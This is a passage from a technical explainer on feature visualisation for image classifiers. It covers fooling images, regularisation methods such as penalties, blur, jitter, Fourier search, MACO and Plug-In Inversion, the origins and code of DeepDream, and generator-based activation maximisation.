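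AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool when each pixel mutated independently. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The researchers then used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

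Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent. Starting from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint noise, they maximised a class's probability until it reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable. Evolutionary algorithms don't use gradients, so checkerboard gradients can't fully explain such images. They suggested that a classifier divides up the entire space of images, and that the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy.

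Retraining AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class reduced AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. With the digit classifier, however, evolution still found new fooling images after fifteen rounds of retraining.

Some fooling images contained hints of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish". Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the repetition contributed to the classification. Constraints that suppress patterns people find meaningless may therefore also suppress something the network uses.

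### Penalties on pixel values

The simplest remedy is the L2 penalty from the first section, $\lambda\|x\|_2^2$. In practice one can shrink the image a little at every step, measuring pixel values from the average photograph:

$$x \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.01$. The penalty suppresses extreme pixel values and lowers contrast. It does not directly reduce noise, because $\|x\|_2^2$ does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. For a linear unit, the best image under this penalty is $w/(2\lambda)$, the same static at a lower contrast. In a deep network the gradient changes during optimisation, so the penalty can do more than lower contrast. Simonyan and colleagues used it to produce pictures with recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

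Total variation takes the arrangement of pixels into account by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. One version sums the squared differences. For the row of pixels (0, 1, 2, 3), the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and for (0, 3, 0, 3) it is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. Total variation is therefore nine times higher for the alternating row, whereas the L2 penalty is similar for both rows, at 14 and 18.

The squared version is hard on edges. The row (0, 0, 3, 3) contains one clean edge and costs 9, three times as much as the gradual slope. Flovik uses a version with a square root, summed over every pixel $p$ in each colour channel:

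$$TV(x) = \sum_{p}\sqrt{h_p^2 + v_p^2},$$

where $h_p$ is the difference between the pixel and its neighbour on the right, and $v_p$ the difference between the pixel and the one below. Along a single row this is the sum of the absolute differences. The slope and the clean edge then both cost 3, and the flickering row costs 9. Fur, grass and other fine textures still suffer, since they alternate much as noise does.

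The weight of the penalty is hard to set. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) varied it while optimising images for the "ATM" class of a ResNet-50, and found that low weights gave noise and high weights gave blur. They also note that the best weights differ greatly between architectures and training sets, so a weight that works for one network may be useless for another.

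### Blurring after every step

Instead of adding a penalty, one can blur the image slightly at each step. Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, credit this to *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, the 2015 toolbox paper, and write the update as

$$x \leftarrow r(x) + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $r$ is the blur. The group had already tried it in the supplement to their work on fooling images.

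The Fourier transform shows what a blur does. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes of various widths and orientations. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Narrow stripes have a high frequency, and static contains a lot of them. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{p^2}\right).$$

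With $\sigma = 1$, one blur leaves 29% of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels and 95% of one that repeats every 20. Five blurs leave 0.2% of the 4-pixel wave and 78% of the 20-pixel wave. Because the blur is repeated at every step, a much weaker one is enough, and the fooling-image supplement uses a radius of 0.3 pixels.

*Feature Visualization* explains that blurring the image is equivalent to an L2 penalty on its Fourier components, with a higher weight at higher frequencies. Sharp edges also need high frequencies, so blurring softens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter averages mainly neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so it preserves edges somewhat better.

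This kind of update works even if $r$ has no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, combined the blur with an operation that set the faintest 20% of pixels to zero. The average confidence was 98.6% with the L2 penalty alone. When they used smaller gradient steps and a somewhat stronger blur, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer, which justifies a slightly lower activation.

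### Jitter, rotation and scaling

Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced another approach in 2015, which was to shift the image by a few random pixels before each step. Later work added small rotations and changes of scale. The search then looks for an image that excites the unit on average over all these transformations $\tau$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big].$$

Computing the average exactly would be slow, so each step uses one random transformation.

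Suppose the weights of a linear unit alternate along a row between +0.01 and −0.01, so that its preferred pattern is stripes one pixel wide. If the image is shifted by one pixel in half of the steps, each pixel is multiplied by the positive weight as often as by the negative one. Its average weight is then zero, so drawing the stripes doesn't raise the unit's average activation. The same shift would have little effect on stripes 20 pixels wide. For a linear unit, jitter is therefore equivalent, on average, to blurring the weights.

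Jitter is more selective in a deep network. A channel that detects eyes will usually still detect an eye that has moved by one pixel, so jitter can preserve the eye's fine detail while removing detail that works only in one exact position. Jitter also keeps moving the image relative to the fixed checkerboard pattern in the gradients, which spreads that pattern out.

Random transformations can hide a unit's preference if its response depends on exact position. Jitter would wipe out the preferred pattern of the striped unit above, and large rotations would hide a preference for one orientation. *Feature Visualization* therefore uses small transformations. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Olah and colleagues found even a small amount of transformation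 very effective, especially when combined with some control on high frequencies.

### Searching in Fourier space

The control they preferred was to change the variables of the search. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted Fourier coefficients $z$ and computed the image from them:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and $s$ holds one scaling factor per frequency, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. The factors are modelled on photographs, in which amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to frequency.

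The scaling matters because a Fourier transform alone only rotates the coordinate system, so plain gradient ascent on unscaled coefficients would follow the same path as on pixels. With scaling, the factor $s$ is applied twice, once when the gradient passes back to $z$ and once when $z$ is converted to an image. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels has a tenth of the scaling factor of one that repeats every 40, so for equal gradients it grows a hundred times more slowly. *Feature Visualization* uses Adam, an optimiser that evens out the step sizes of the individual variables, so the difference is closer to tenfold.

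Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix $C$ of these values on the training set, factored it as $C = LL^\top$ (a Cholesky decomposition), and searched over uncorrelated values $u$, with the colour given by $Lu$. A plain gradient step in $u$ changes the colour in proportion to $C$ times the gradient with respect to colour. If the channels have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, a push of (1, 0, 0) towards pure red becomes (1, 0.9, 0.9), which is mostly a change in brightness. This suppresses the garish rainbow colours of earlier images. Strongly coloured features can still appear, but they take longer.

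### Penalties and preconditioners

A change of variables like this is a preconditioner. It changes the route the search takes and how fast it moves in each direction. The search can still reach the same images, and the maxima stay where they were, whereas a penalty changes the maxima.

Let $u$ stand for the amount of broad structure in an image and $v$ for the amount of fine noise, and suppose the response is

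$$a = -\tfrac12(u-1)^2 - \tfrac12(v-1)^2,$$

which is highest at $u = v = 1$. Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac92 v^2$ moves the best value of $v$ from 1 to 0.1, and it stays there however long the search runs. Now drop the penalty and start from zero, with a step size of 0.1 for $u$ and 0.001 for $v$. After 50 steps, $u$ is 0.995 and $v$ only 0.049, so the image looks clean. After 5,000 steps, $v$ is 0.993 and the noise is back.

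Blurring the image penalises high frequencies. Blurring the gradient before adding it to the image, which Øygard introduced in 2015, only slows their growth. They can still build up if the gradient keeps reinforcing them, so both real edges and persistent noise can survive.

A real network's response, unlike the example's, has many maxima, and the route the search takes determines which one it reaches. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether their preconditioner was just speeding up the search or also steering it towards cleaner images. The results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not yet converged. But the preconditioner also seemed to reduce high frequencies when every other constraint was off. In practice they stopped at 2,560 steps, and that choice also constrains the image.

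### Deeper networks and transformers

Researchers developed these methods on networks such as AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. The methods work less well on newer architectures, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The team used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 logits of a vision transformer, and compared the average magnitude at each frequency with that of ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies, which the team hadn't seen with LeNet and VGG. They suspect that in very deep models the scaling can't hold back the high frequencies, as one would expect of a preconditioner when the gradient pushes strongly and steadily towards them.

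An older weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, is that most hand-made constraints only match the local statistics of photographs. An image for "bell pepper" may still show several pieces of shiny green skin instead of one pepper. Perhaps the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or perhaps it did, but a pixel-by-pixel search can raise the score most easily by adding another piece.

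Plug-In Inversion addresses both problems by relying on transformations alone, with no penalty to tune. Besides jitter, it uses ColorShift, which gives every colour channel a random contrast $\sigma$ and a random offset $\mu$:

$$\text{ColorShift}(x) = \sigma x - \mu.$$

ColorShift's offset lies between −1 and 1, and its contrast between about 0.37 and 2.7. Each step averages the classification loss over up to 32 differently coloured copies of the image. In the "ATM" experiment, the weight of the total variation penalty hardly mattered once ColorShift was used, and the search worked even without the penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that colour alone is no longer enough to achieve a low loss, so the image has to contain meaningful shapes.

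To improve the composition, the method starts with a small, low-resolution patch. In each of seven stages, it enlarges the patch, surrounds it with random noise, and optimises the result for 400 steps. The main object therefore tends to form in the middle instead of scattering towards the edges. DeepDream's octaves also go from small images to large ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the settings on one ResNet-50 and then reused them on dozens of networks, including vision transformers and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention. To test the method, they made one image per class and ran other classifiers on the images. These classifiers predicted the intended class for 77.0% of the images made from the transformer ViT-B/32, compared with 35.2% when the images were made with L2 and total variation penalties instead. For ResMLP, the older method did slightly better, 51.3% to 49.2%.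 The new method's colours also look unnatural, which is expected because it repeatedly scrambles them.

Fel and colleagues took a stricter line with MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization). They fix the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and let the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{ImageNet}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|.$$

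High frequencies can't accumulate however long the search runs, because $r$ never changes. Fixing $r$ is a hard constraint rather than a penalty or a preconditioner, so it excludes most images from the search. The idea draws on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two transformations, a random crop (on average a quarter of the image) and a little uniform noise, and runs for 256 steps.

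On 500 classes, MACO's images were closer to real photographs than the Fourier method's. For a standard vision transformer, the FID, a measure of the distance between sets of generated and real images, was 242 for MACO and 258 for the Fourier method. This gain is modest, and both sets are still far from photographs. The difference was clearer in tests with six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 48% to 84% of MACO's images and 25% to 62% of the Fourier images.

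Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time on FlexiViT, another transformer. Without the crop and the noise, MACO's FID rose from about 210 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its transformations. MACO still did slightly better on another measure of distance from real photographs. So a natural spectrum doesn't keep adversarial patterns out by itself. A search can evidently build them from phases alone, and the transformations do much to keep them out. Removing the transformations also raised the logit from 5.1 to 11.7, the usual trade of readability for activation.

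The fixed spectrum forces every image to contain the average amount of every frequency, even when the target doesn't call for it, so some of the image is bound to be filler. MACO partly compensates with a transparency mask, which averages the size of the pixel gradients over the whole run and fades out the areas that mattered least. A more serious limitation, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge, is that a network may rely on something that no natural spectrum would show. Constraining the image to look natural could then hide the fault that someone is looking for.

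A test of MACO with 174 people is some evidence that its images are useful. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which copy would activate a class unit more. Those who had seen MACO images of the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier images, and the Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images. The transformer's units were harder to predict than those of the two convolutional networks.

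*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim that MACO was the first method to work on large modern networks without a learned model of images. This seems too strong, at least for output classes, because Plug-In Inversion had produced class images from vision transformers the year before MACO.

### What researchers used in 2025

Researchers were using both old and new constraints in 2025. For ResNet-18, Flovik used L2 and total variation penalties with padding, jitter, scaling and rotation, a combination that would have been familiar ten years earlier. Zhu and Cangelosi searched in Fourier space for 1,000 steps with random transformations, and got recognisable but diffuse class images even from a vision transformer. This seems to conflict with Fel and colleagues' view that the Fourier method fails on such models. Zhu and Cangelosi's algorithm as printed has no frequency scaling, so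 the transformations may be mainly responsible for the result.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO on five classifiers. For each prediction, they found the six neurons that contributed most, optimised an image to excite all six, and checked whether the classifier gave this image the same label as the original photograph. The labels matched in 92% of cases for ResNet-50, but in only 11% for a vision transformer. When they replaced the transformer's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, the figure rose to 99%. MACO's constraint was the same both times, so the poor images came from the choice of target.

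Learned image models and robustly trained networks can also keep the image from turning into noise. The following hand-designed remedies address the most common faults.

| Symptom | What to try | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few extremely bright or dark pixels | L2 penalty | Contrast |
| Fine static or a checkerboard | Jitter, rotation and scaling, with a scaled Fourier search | Patterns that depend on exact position or orientation |
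| Static that remains after this | Total variation, or a slight blur at each step | Edges and fine texture |
| A blurry image without edges | A lower penalty weight, or blurring the gradient instead of the image | Some noise returns |
| Garish colours | Decorrelated colours | Strong colours take longer to form |
| A clean image that becomes noisy late in the run | Stopping earlier, or adding a penalty | A weaker response |
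| Scattered parts, or an object cut off at the edge | Starting from a small central patch and enlarging it | A bias towards one central object |
| Noise from a transformer or very deep network | Plug-In Inversion | Natural colours |
| | MACO | Features that need an unusual spectrum |
| A clean image that the network doesn't assign to the expected class | A different target, such as a sparse-autoencoder feature | Training a second network |

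## DeepDream step by step

DeepDream starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer of a classifier already detects in it. To avoid static, it jitters the image, takes only a few steps, and processes the image at several sizes in turn.

### How Mordvintsev came to the method

Alexander Mordvintsev was a computer vision engineer at Google in Zurich, on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. He studied convolutional networks in the fifth of his working time that Google let engineers spend on other projects. Miller's *DeepDream* dates the discovery to the early hours of 18 May 2015, when a noise woke Mordvintsev and he sat down to write the code. In *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019), Mordvintsev recalls a nightmare rather than a noise, and one of the early images, "Custard Apple", is dated 16 May, so Miller's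 date may be slightly off.

Mordvintsev told Bailey that he was attempting super-resolution, which sharpens a picture by adding plausible detail. The network added detail, but not the kind he expected. According to Miller, he was building on papers from an Oxford team that had reconstructed photographs from a network's hidden layers. Miller writes that this team adjusted the connections between neurons. If the papers are Mahendran and Vedaldi's, as seems likely, this is a mistake, because they kept the connection weights fixed and changed the image, as Mordvintsev did. They aimed to match a photograph's activations, whereas Mordvintsev aimed to increase them.

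For his first test, Mordvintsev cropped a picture of a cat and a beagle to show only the cat. In the result, the animal had two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches, and there were a couple of spiders in the background. He posted several images on an internal Google site that night, and they spread quickly through the company.

About a week before Google published an explanation, one picture leaked to Reddit with a caption claiming that a computer had made it on its own. VICE's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine* describes users arguing over whether it was a hoax by a human artist. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published their post on 17 June 2015, according to press reports at the time (Google's page now shows 18 June). They released the code on 1 July and wrote in *DeepDream* (2015) that they did so because of questions from programmers and artists.

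### Class images and amplified photographs

The June post covers two procedures that later accounts often treat as one. In the first, class inversion, Mordvintsev and colleagues start from random noise and change it towards what the network classifies as a banana, while constraining the image's statistics to resemble those of natural images. They give the correlation between neighbouring pixels as an example, but they don't name the constraint they used or give any settings. Simonyan and colleagues had already made class images in much the same way.

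The second procedure amplifies a photograph and involves no class. The team called the technique "Inceptionism", after the network's Inception architecture. The name DeepDream dates from the July code release, which implements only the second procedure.

### One step of the released code

The code is a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. It uses Caffe, a neural network framework of the time, to run GoogLeNet, a version of Inception trained on ImageNet. By default, it amplifies the output of `inception_4c`, the fifth of the network's nine Inception blocks.

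Each step begins with jitter. The code picks two random whole numbers between −32 and 32 and shifts the image by that many pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The shift works against patterns that excite the network only in one exact position.

The code then runs the shifted image through the network only as far as the chosen layer, so it never computes the 1,000 class scores. The image can therefore be almost any size, because convolutional filters can slide over large or small pictures and only the final classifier needs an input of fixed size.

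The target is the sum of the squared activations in that layer,

$$T(x) = \tfrac12\sum_i a_i(x)^2,$$

where the factor of ½ is there for convenience. The derivative of $T$ with respect to each activation $a_i$ is $a_i$ itself. The code therefore needs only one line to set the target, `dst.diff[:] = dst.data`, which copies the activations into the place where Caffe expects their gradient. Backpropagation then carries this gradient down to the pixels. (The notebook's text mentions the L2 norm, without the square. The two gradients differ only by an overall factor, which the next line of code cancels.)

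With $g$ for the gradient at the pixels, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x + 1.5\,\frac{g}{\operatorname{mean}|g|}.$$

The mean is taken over all pixels and all three colours. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a colour value therefore changes by 1.5 on average in every step, however large the raw gradient is. A value with ten times the average gradient changes by 15. Because the average change is fixed, a step size that suits one layer won't be wildly wrong for another, which makes it easy to switch layers. The steps also don't shrink on average as the search nears a peak, so the search ends only after a set number of steps.

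Finally, the code shifts the image back and clips any values outside the range from 0 to 255.

### Four octaves of a sky photograph

The full algorithm applies ten of these steps at each of four image sizes, or octaves, from small to large. Each octave is 1.4 times as wide and as high as the one before. (In music an octave is a doubling, so the name is a loose one.) The notebook's example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 1024 pixels wide and 575 high. Dividing repeatedly by 1.4 and rounding gives the sizes in this table:

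| Octave | Size in pixels | Steps | Final width of a pattern drawn 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 10 | 275 pixels |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 10 | 196 pixels |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 10 | 140 pixels |
| 4 | 1024 × 575 | 10 | 100 pixels |

The run takes 40 steps, but because the early octaves are small, it processes only about as many pixels as 19 steps at full size.

The last column shows the purpose of the octaves. A unit in a given layer responds to a patch of a fixed number of pixels, so on the full-size photograph it can only produce details of a certain size. On the smallest version, the same patch covers 2.7 times as much of the scene in each direction. An animal's head that forms there can fill a whole cloud in the finished picture, and later octaves add smaller features to it, such as eyes in the fur. Miller describes the result as big and small creatures at once, with a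 fractal look. A later version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* notes that the network learned from images of 224 × 224 pixels, so it may miss the content of a high-resolution photograph unless the photograph is shrunk first.

The simplest way to move up an octave would be to enlarge the altered picture, but this would blur the photograph. The code enlarges only the changes. Let $b_k$ be the original photograph at the size of octave $k$, and $d_k$ the detail that the network has added by the end of that octave. Each octave starts from

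$$x_k = b_k + \text{enlarge}(d_{k-1}),$$

with $d_0 = 0$. After ten steps have turned $x_k$ into $x_k'$, the code stores

$$d_k = x_k' - b_k$$

and goes on to the next size. In the example, the detail from the 373-pixel version is stretched to 522 pixels and added to a fresh 522-pixel copy of the sky, which is as sharp as that size allows. Only the invented parts ever go through repeated enlargement, and the next ten steps sharpen those again. Fort and Whitaker's inversion of CLIP also works at several resolutions, though it optimises them all together.

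### The feedback loop

If a cloud looks a little like a bird, a step makes it look more like one, and the layer then responds more strongly to the bird in the next step. The squared target makes this loop favour the features that the layer responded to most strongly at the start.

Suppose a layer has two units that respond to unrelated patterns, with responses of 2 and 1. If the target were the plain sum of the responses, each step would strengthen both by the same amount. With steps of 0.1, they would reach 4 and 3 after 20 steps. With the squared target, each unit's push is proportional to its own response, so both grow by 10% per step and reach about 13.5 and 6.7. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 6.7. (The released code normalises its steps, so growth isn't exponential there, but the stronger pattern still gets twice the push.)

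A unit with a response of zero contributes nothing to the change in the image. It can contribute later only if changes made for other units happen to activate it. This would explain why the result depends so much on the original photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. The network seems to have already detected each of these faintly in the photograph.

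### Layers, guides and zooming

The choice of layer has the largest effect on the style. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and higher ones produce parts of animals or whole objects. In the notebook, the earlier layer `inception_3b/5x5_reduce` gives the sky an impressionist texture. But the rule isn't strict. The artist Gene Kogan's *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) include chalice-like bowls, instead of the usual animals, from a still earlier layer.

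The later version of the notebook added a way to steer the result with a second picture, the guide. The code records the guide's activations at some layer. For every position $p$ in the image being changed, it takes the activations of all channels there as a vector $\mathbf{a}_p$ and finds the position in the guide whose vector $\mathbf{g}_q$ matches best, judged by the dot product. The target is then

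$$\sum_p \max_q\; \mathbf{a}_p \cdot \mathbf{g}_q.$$

When the guide is a photograph of flowers, DeepDream pushes each position towards the most similar piece of a flower, instead of towards whatever was already strongest there. This changes the picture's style without retraining the network.

People can also feed the output back in. The notebook runs the whole algorithm, zooms in by 5%, and repeats this for 100 frames, which makes 4,000 steps. After $n$ zooms, the frame covers $0.95^n$ of the original's width. That is 23% by the thirtieth frame and 0.6% by the hundredth, when about six pixels of the original sky remain and everything else in the frame is invented. According to the notebook, the original image becomes irrelevant, random noise works just as well as a start, and some patterns keep coming back, "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting points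 lead to the same few patterns.

The layer, the octaves, the jitter and the rate of zoom all affect which patterns appear in a picture grown from noise in this way, and the programmer chooses all four settings. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore go a bit far when they describe such a picture as purely the result of the neural network.

### Why there are so many animals

DeepDream's pictures are full of dogs, often fused with other animals into what users called "puppyslugs". This is mostly because of the training data. The network learned from the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition competition. For the 2012 edition, the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). That brought the number of breeds to 120,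 or 12% of all classes. Five of the ten classes with the most images were dogs, and the Yorkshire terrier had the most of all (Hawranke and Scherffig, *Hallucinating canines*).

The number of animal classes alone may not explain why animals fill DeepDream's pictures, since the challenge also had many classes of household objects, which rarely appear. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) suggests that this is because objects such as saxophones and umbrellas have so little in common visually, while all birds have eyes and beaks. A unit that detects eyes is useful for hundreds of classes, so it makes sense for a network to devote a lot of its capacity to such features. Telling 120 dog breeds apart must also take many units that specialise in muzzles, ears and fur.

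The same code draws buildings and landscapes when it uses a network trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places. This is good evidence that the animals come from the training data rather than the algorithm. But because the photographs and the labels both change, it doesn't show whether the dogs result from the number of dog photographs or from the fineness of the labels. A better comparison would use two networks trained on identical photographs, one with 120 breed labels and one with a single label for "dog". If the second network drew far fewer dogs, the fine labels would be mainly responsible.

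### The dumbbells with arms

The best-known finding in the June post comes from its class images rather than from DeepDream proper. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of "dumbbell" from one of their networks, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully learned what makes something a dumbbell, and suggested that it might never have been shown one without an arm holding it.

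Arms next to a dumbbell very probably raise the dumbbell score, since the search could have produced any image, and it produced ones with arms. The method revealed this without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, which is an advantage over testing photographs, where a researcher would first have to think of arms.

The images don't show whether the network makes mistakes because it associates dumbbells with arms. In a simplified example, two networks each calculate a class score by adding up the evidence, and the strongest rival class scores 6. In network A, the shape of a dumbbell adds 12 and an arm adds 3. In network B, the shape adds 5 and an arm adds 10. Both reach their highest score, 15, when the picture contains a dumbbell and an arm, so both would produce images like those in the post. Yet A recognises a dumbbell lying on the floor (12 against 6) and doesn't mistake a bare arm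 for a dumbbell (3 against 6), while B gets both wrong. The post reports no measurements that would show whether Google's network was more like A or B.

The missing test needs real photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested other classes using photographs of the second kind, which show the cue without the object. They call a cue harmful if it triggers a class even when the object is missing, but note that people use context too, so relying on a cue isn't a fault in itself. To find candidates, they optimised images for components of each class score and looked for ones showing something other than the class. For one component of "hummingbird", the optimised image showed a bird feeder and no bird. They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers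 labelled them "hummingbird".

The feeder was clearly visible in only 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and partly visible in another 15%. So a network can learn a harmful cue from a minority of its examples. If the same holds for dumbbells, Google's network could have learned to rely on arms even if many of its training photographs showed dumbbells without them.

"Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues assembled such photographs, so classifiers probably do rely on some accompanying cue for it, though not necessarily an arm. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for misleading cues in five newer models that handle both images and text, choosing from 32 candidates per class suggested by GPT-4. For dumbbells, the cues with the largest effect were a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker and floor tiles. These results provide little evidence about arms, which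 may not have been among the candidates, and none about the 2015 network.

### Penalties that DeepDream never had

The DeepDream notebook has no penalty on the image's L2 norm or total variation, although descriptions of DeepDream in several later papers include both. The code does use an L2 norm, but it is the norm of the layer's activations, and increasing it is the only objective. The jitter, the clipping, the octaves, the starting photograph and the limit of 40 steps constrain the image.

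The error goes back at least to *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019), which describes DeepDream as turning noise into an image of a chosen class, with both penalties added to a classification loss. Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) and Kazemi and colleagues (2024) also attribute the penalties to DeepDream. Kazemi and colleagues name L2 and total variation in their review of earlier work, but L1 and total variation in their method section.

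All three papers present DeepDream as a method of class inversion, so they seem to conflate the post's class images with the algorithm Google released. The post doesn't name the constraint behind the class images, but it could well have been total variation, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Another possible source of the confusion is *Deep Dreaming in Keras* (2016), an independent version of the program written for another framework. It subtracts an L2 penalty and a "continuity" penalty, a form of total variation, from the target. Someone who knew DeepDream from this code would have described it as the papers do.

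The mistake matters when papers use DeepDream as a baseline. Yin and colleagues reasonably measure how well class inversion works with two simple penalties, but they wrongly label that row of their comparison "DeepDream".

### Artists and later tools

Websites soon let people without programming skills run DeepDream on photographs they uploaded. KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* mentions one that offered a choice between "a nap" and "a night's sleep", which set how long the feedback loop ran. The original post had drawn 2,324 comments by then. Rhizome, an organisation for digital art, thought part of the appeal was the promise of seeing an algorithm at work.

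Bailey, who collects digital art, recalls DeepDream images being everywhere for a month or so and then disappearing, and at first thought that sharing the code had been a mistake. Mordvintsev disagreed. People had told him that DeepDream was why they went into machine learning, and he was still finding new patterns in the same network by choosing more carefully what to amplify.

Some artists changed the network to get images other than DeepDream's usual dogs. Mario Klingemann trained one on album covers, whose "skull" category tended to turn any face into a skull. He also switched off selected activations to produce unusual textures.

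Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, but the method still appears in teaching material. The Keras example *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) keeps the octaves. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial normalises the gradient by its standard deviation instead of its mean absolute value, which has much the same effect.

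## Getting realistic images from generators, stored statistics and robust classifiers

Jitter, total variation and the other hand-made constraints suppress static but rarely produce whole objects. To get whole objects, researchers have had to add more information about what photographs look like. Some search through the inputs of a trained image generator, some use statistics that the classifier stored during its training, and some retrain the classifier so that its gradients look less like noise. These methods make the pictures much more realistic, but they also make it harder to say what the pictures show about the network under study.

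### Searching a generator's inputs

An image generator turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reverse part of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The code consisted of the 4,096 activations in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator to rebuild ImageNet photographs from their codes. Each rebuilt picture had to match the original's pixels and produce similar activations in CaffeNet. It also had to pass as real to a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell rebuilt pictures from photographs.

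For activation maximisation, the generator $G$ and the network under study both stay fixed. The search changes only the code $y$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\,a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\,\big].$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept every number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

Each step involves both networks. The generator turns the code into an image, and the network under study turns the image into an activation. Backpropagation then computes the gradient at the pixels, as usual, and carries it on through the generator to the code:

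$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial y} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial y}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

The matrix $\partial G/\partial y$ describes how the picture changes when each number in the code changes. Any part of the pixel gradient that the generator can't reproduce drops out.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator can only make them equally bright, so $G(y) = (y, y)$. If a unit's response is $3x_1 - 2.9x_2$, its pixel gradient is $(3, -2.9)$, and a search over pixels would make the first bright and the second dark. The gradient with respect to the code $y$ is $3 - 2.9 = 0.1$, so a search over codes slowly brightens both. A generator keeps out static in this way. However, the resulting image doesn't show that the unit responds mainly to the contrast between the two pixels.

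Codes from convolutional layers produced many copies of the same fragment, while codes from fully connected layers produced coherent scenes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area of the image, so the search cannot easily produce one robin rather than four. A number in a fully connected code can affect the whole image.

They chose the step size, the number of steps and $\lambda$ by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. The resulting images are therefore recognisable and activate the neuron, but may not be the ones that activate it most.

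### Testing where the content came from

The natural colours and whole objects might come from the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout.

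The images for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects and realistic colours. Those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The generator was the same for both sets of classes, so the difference must have come from the classifiers.

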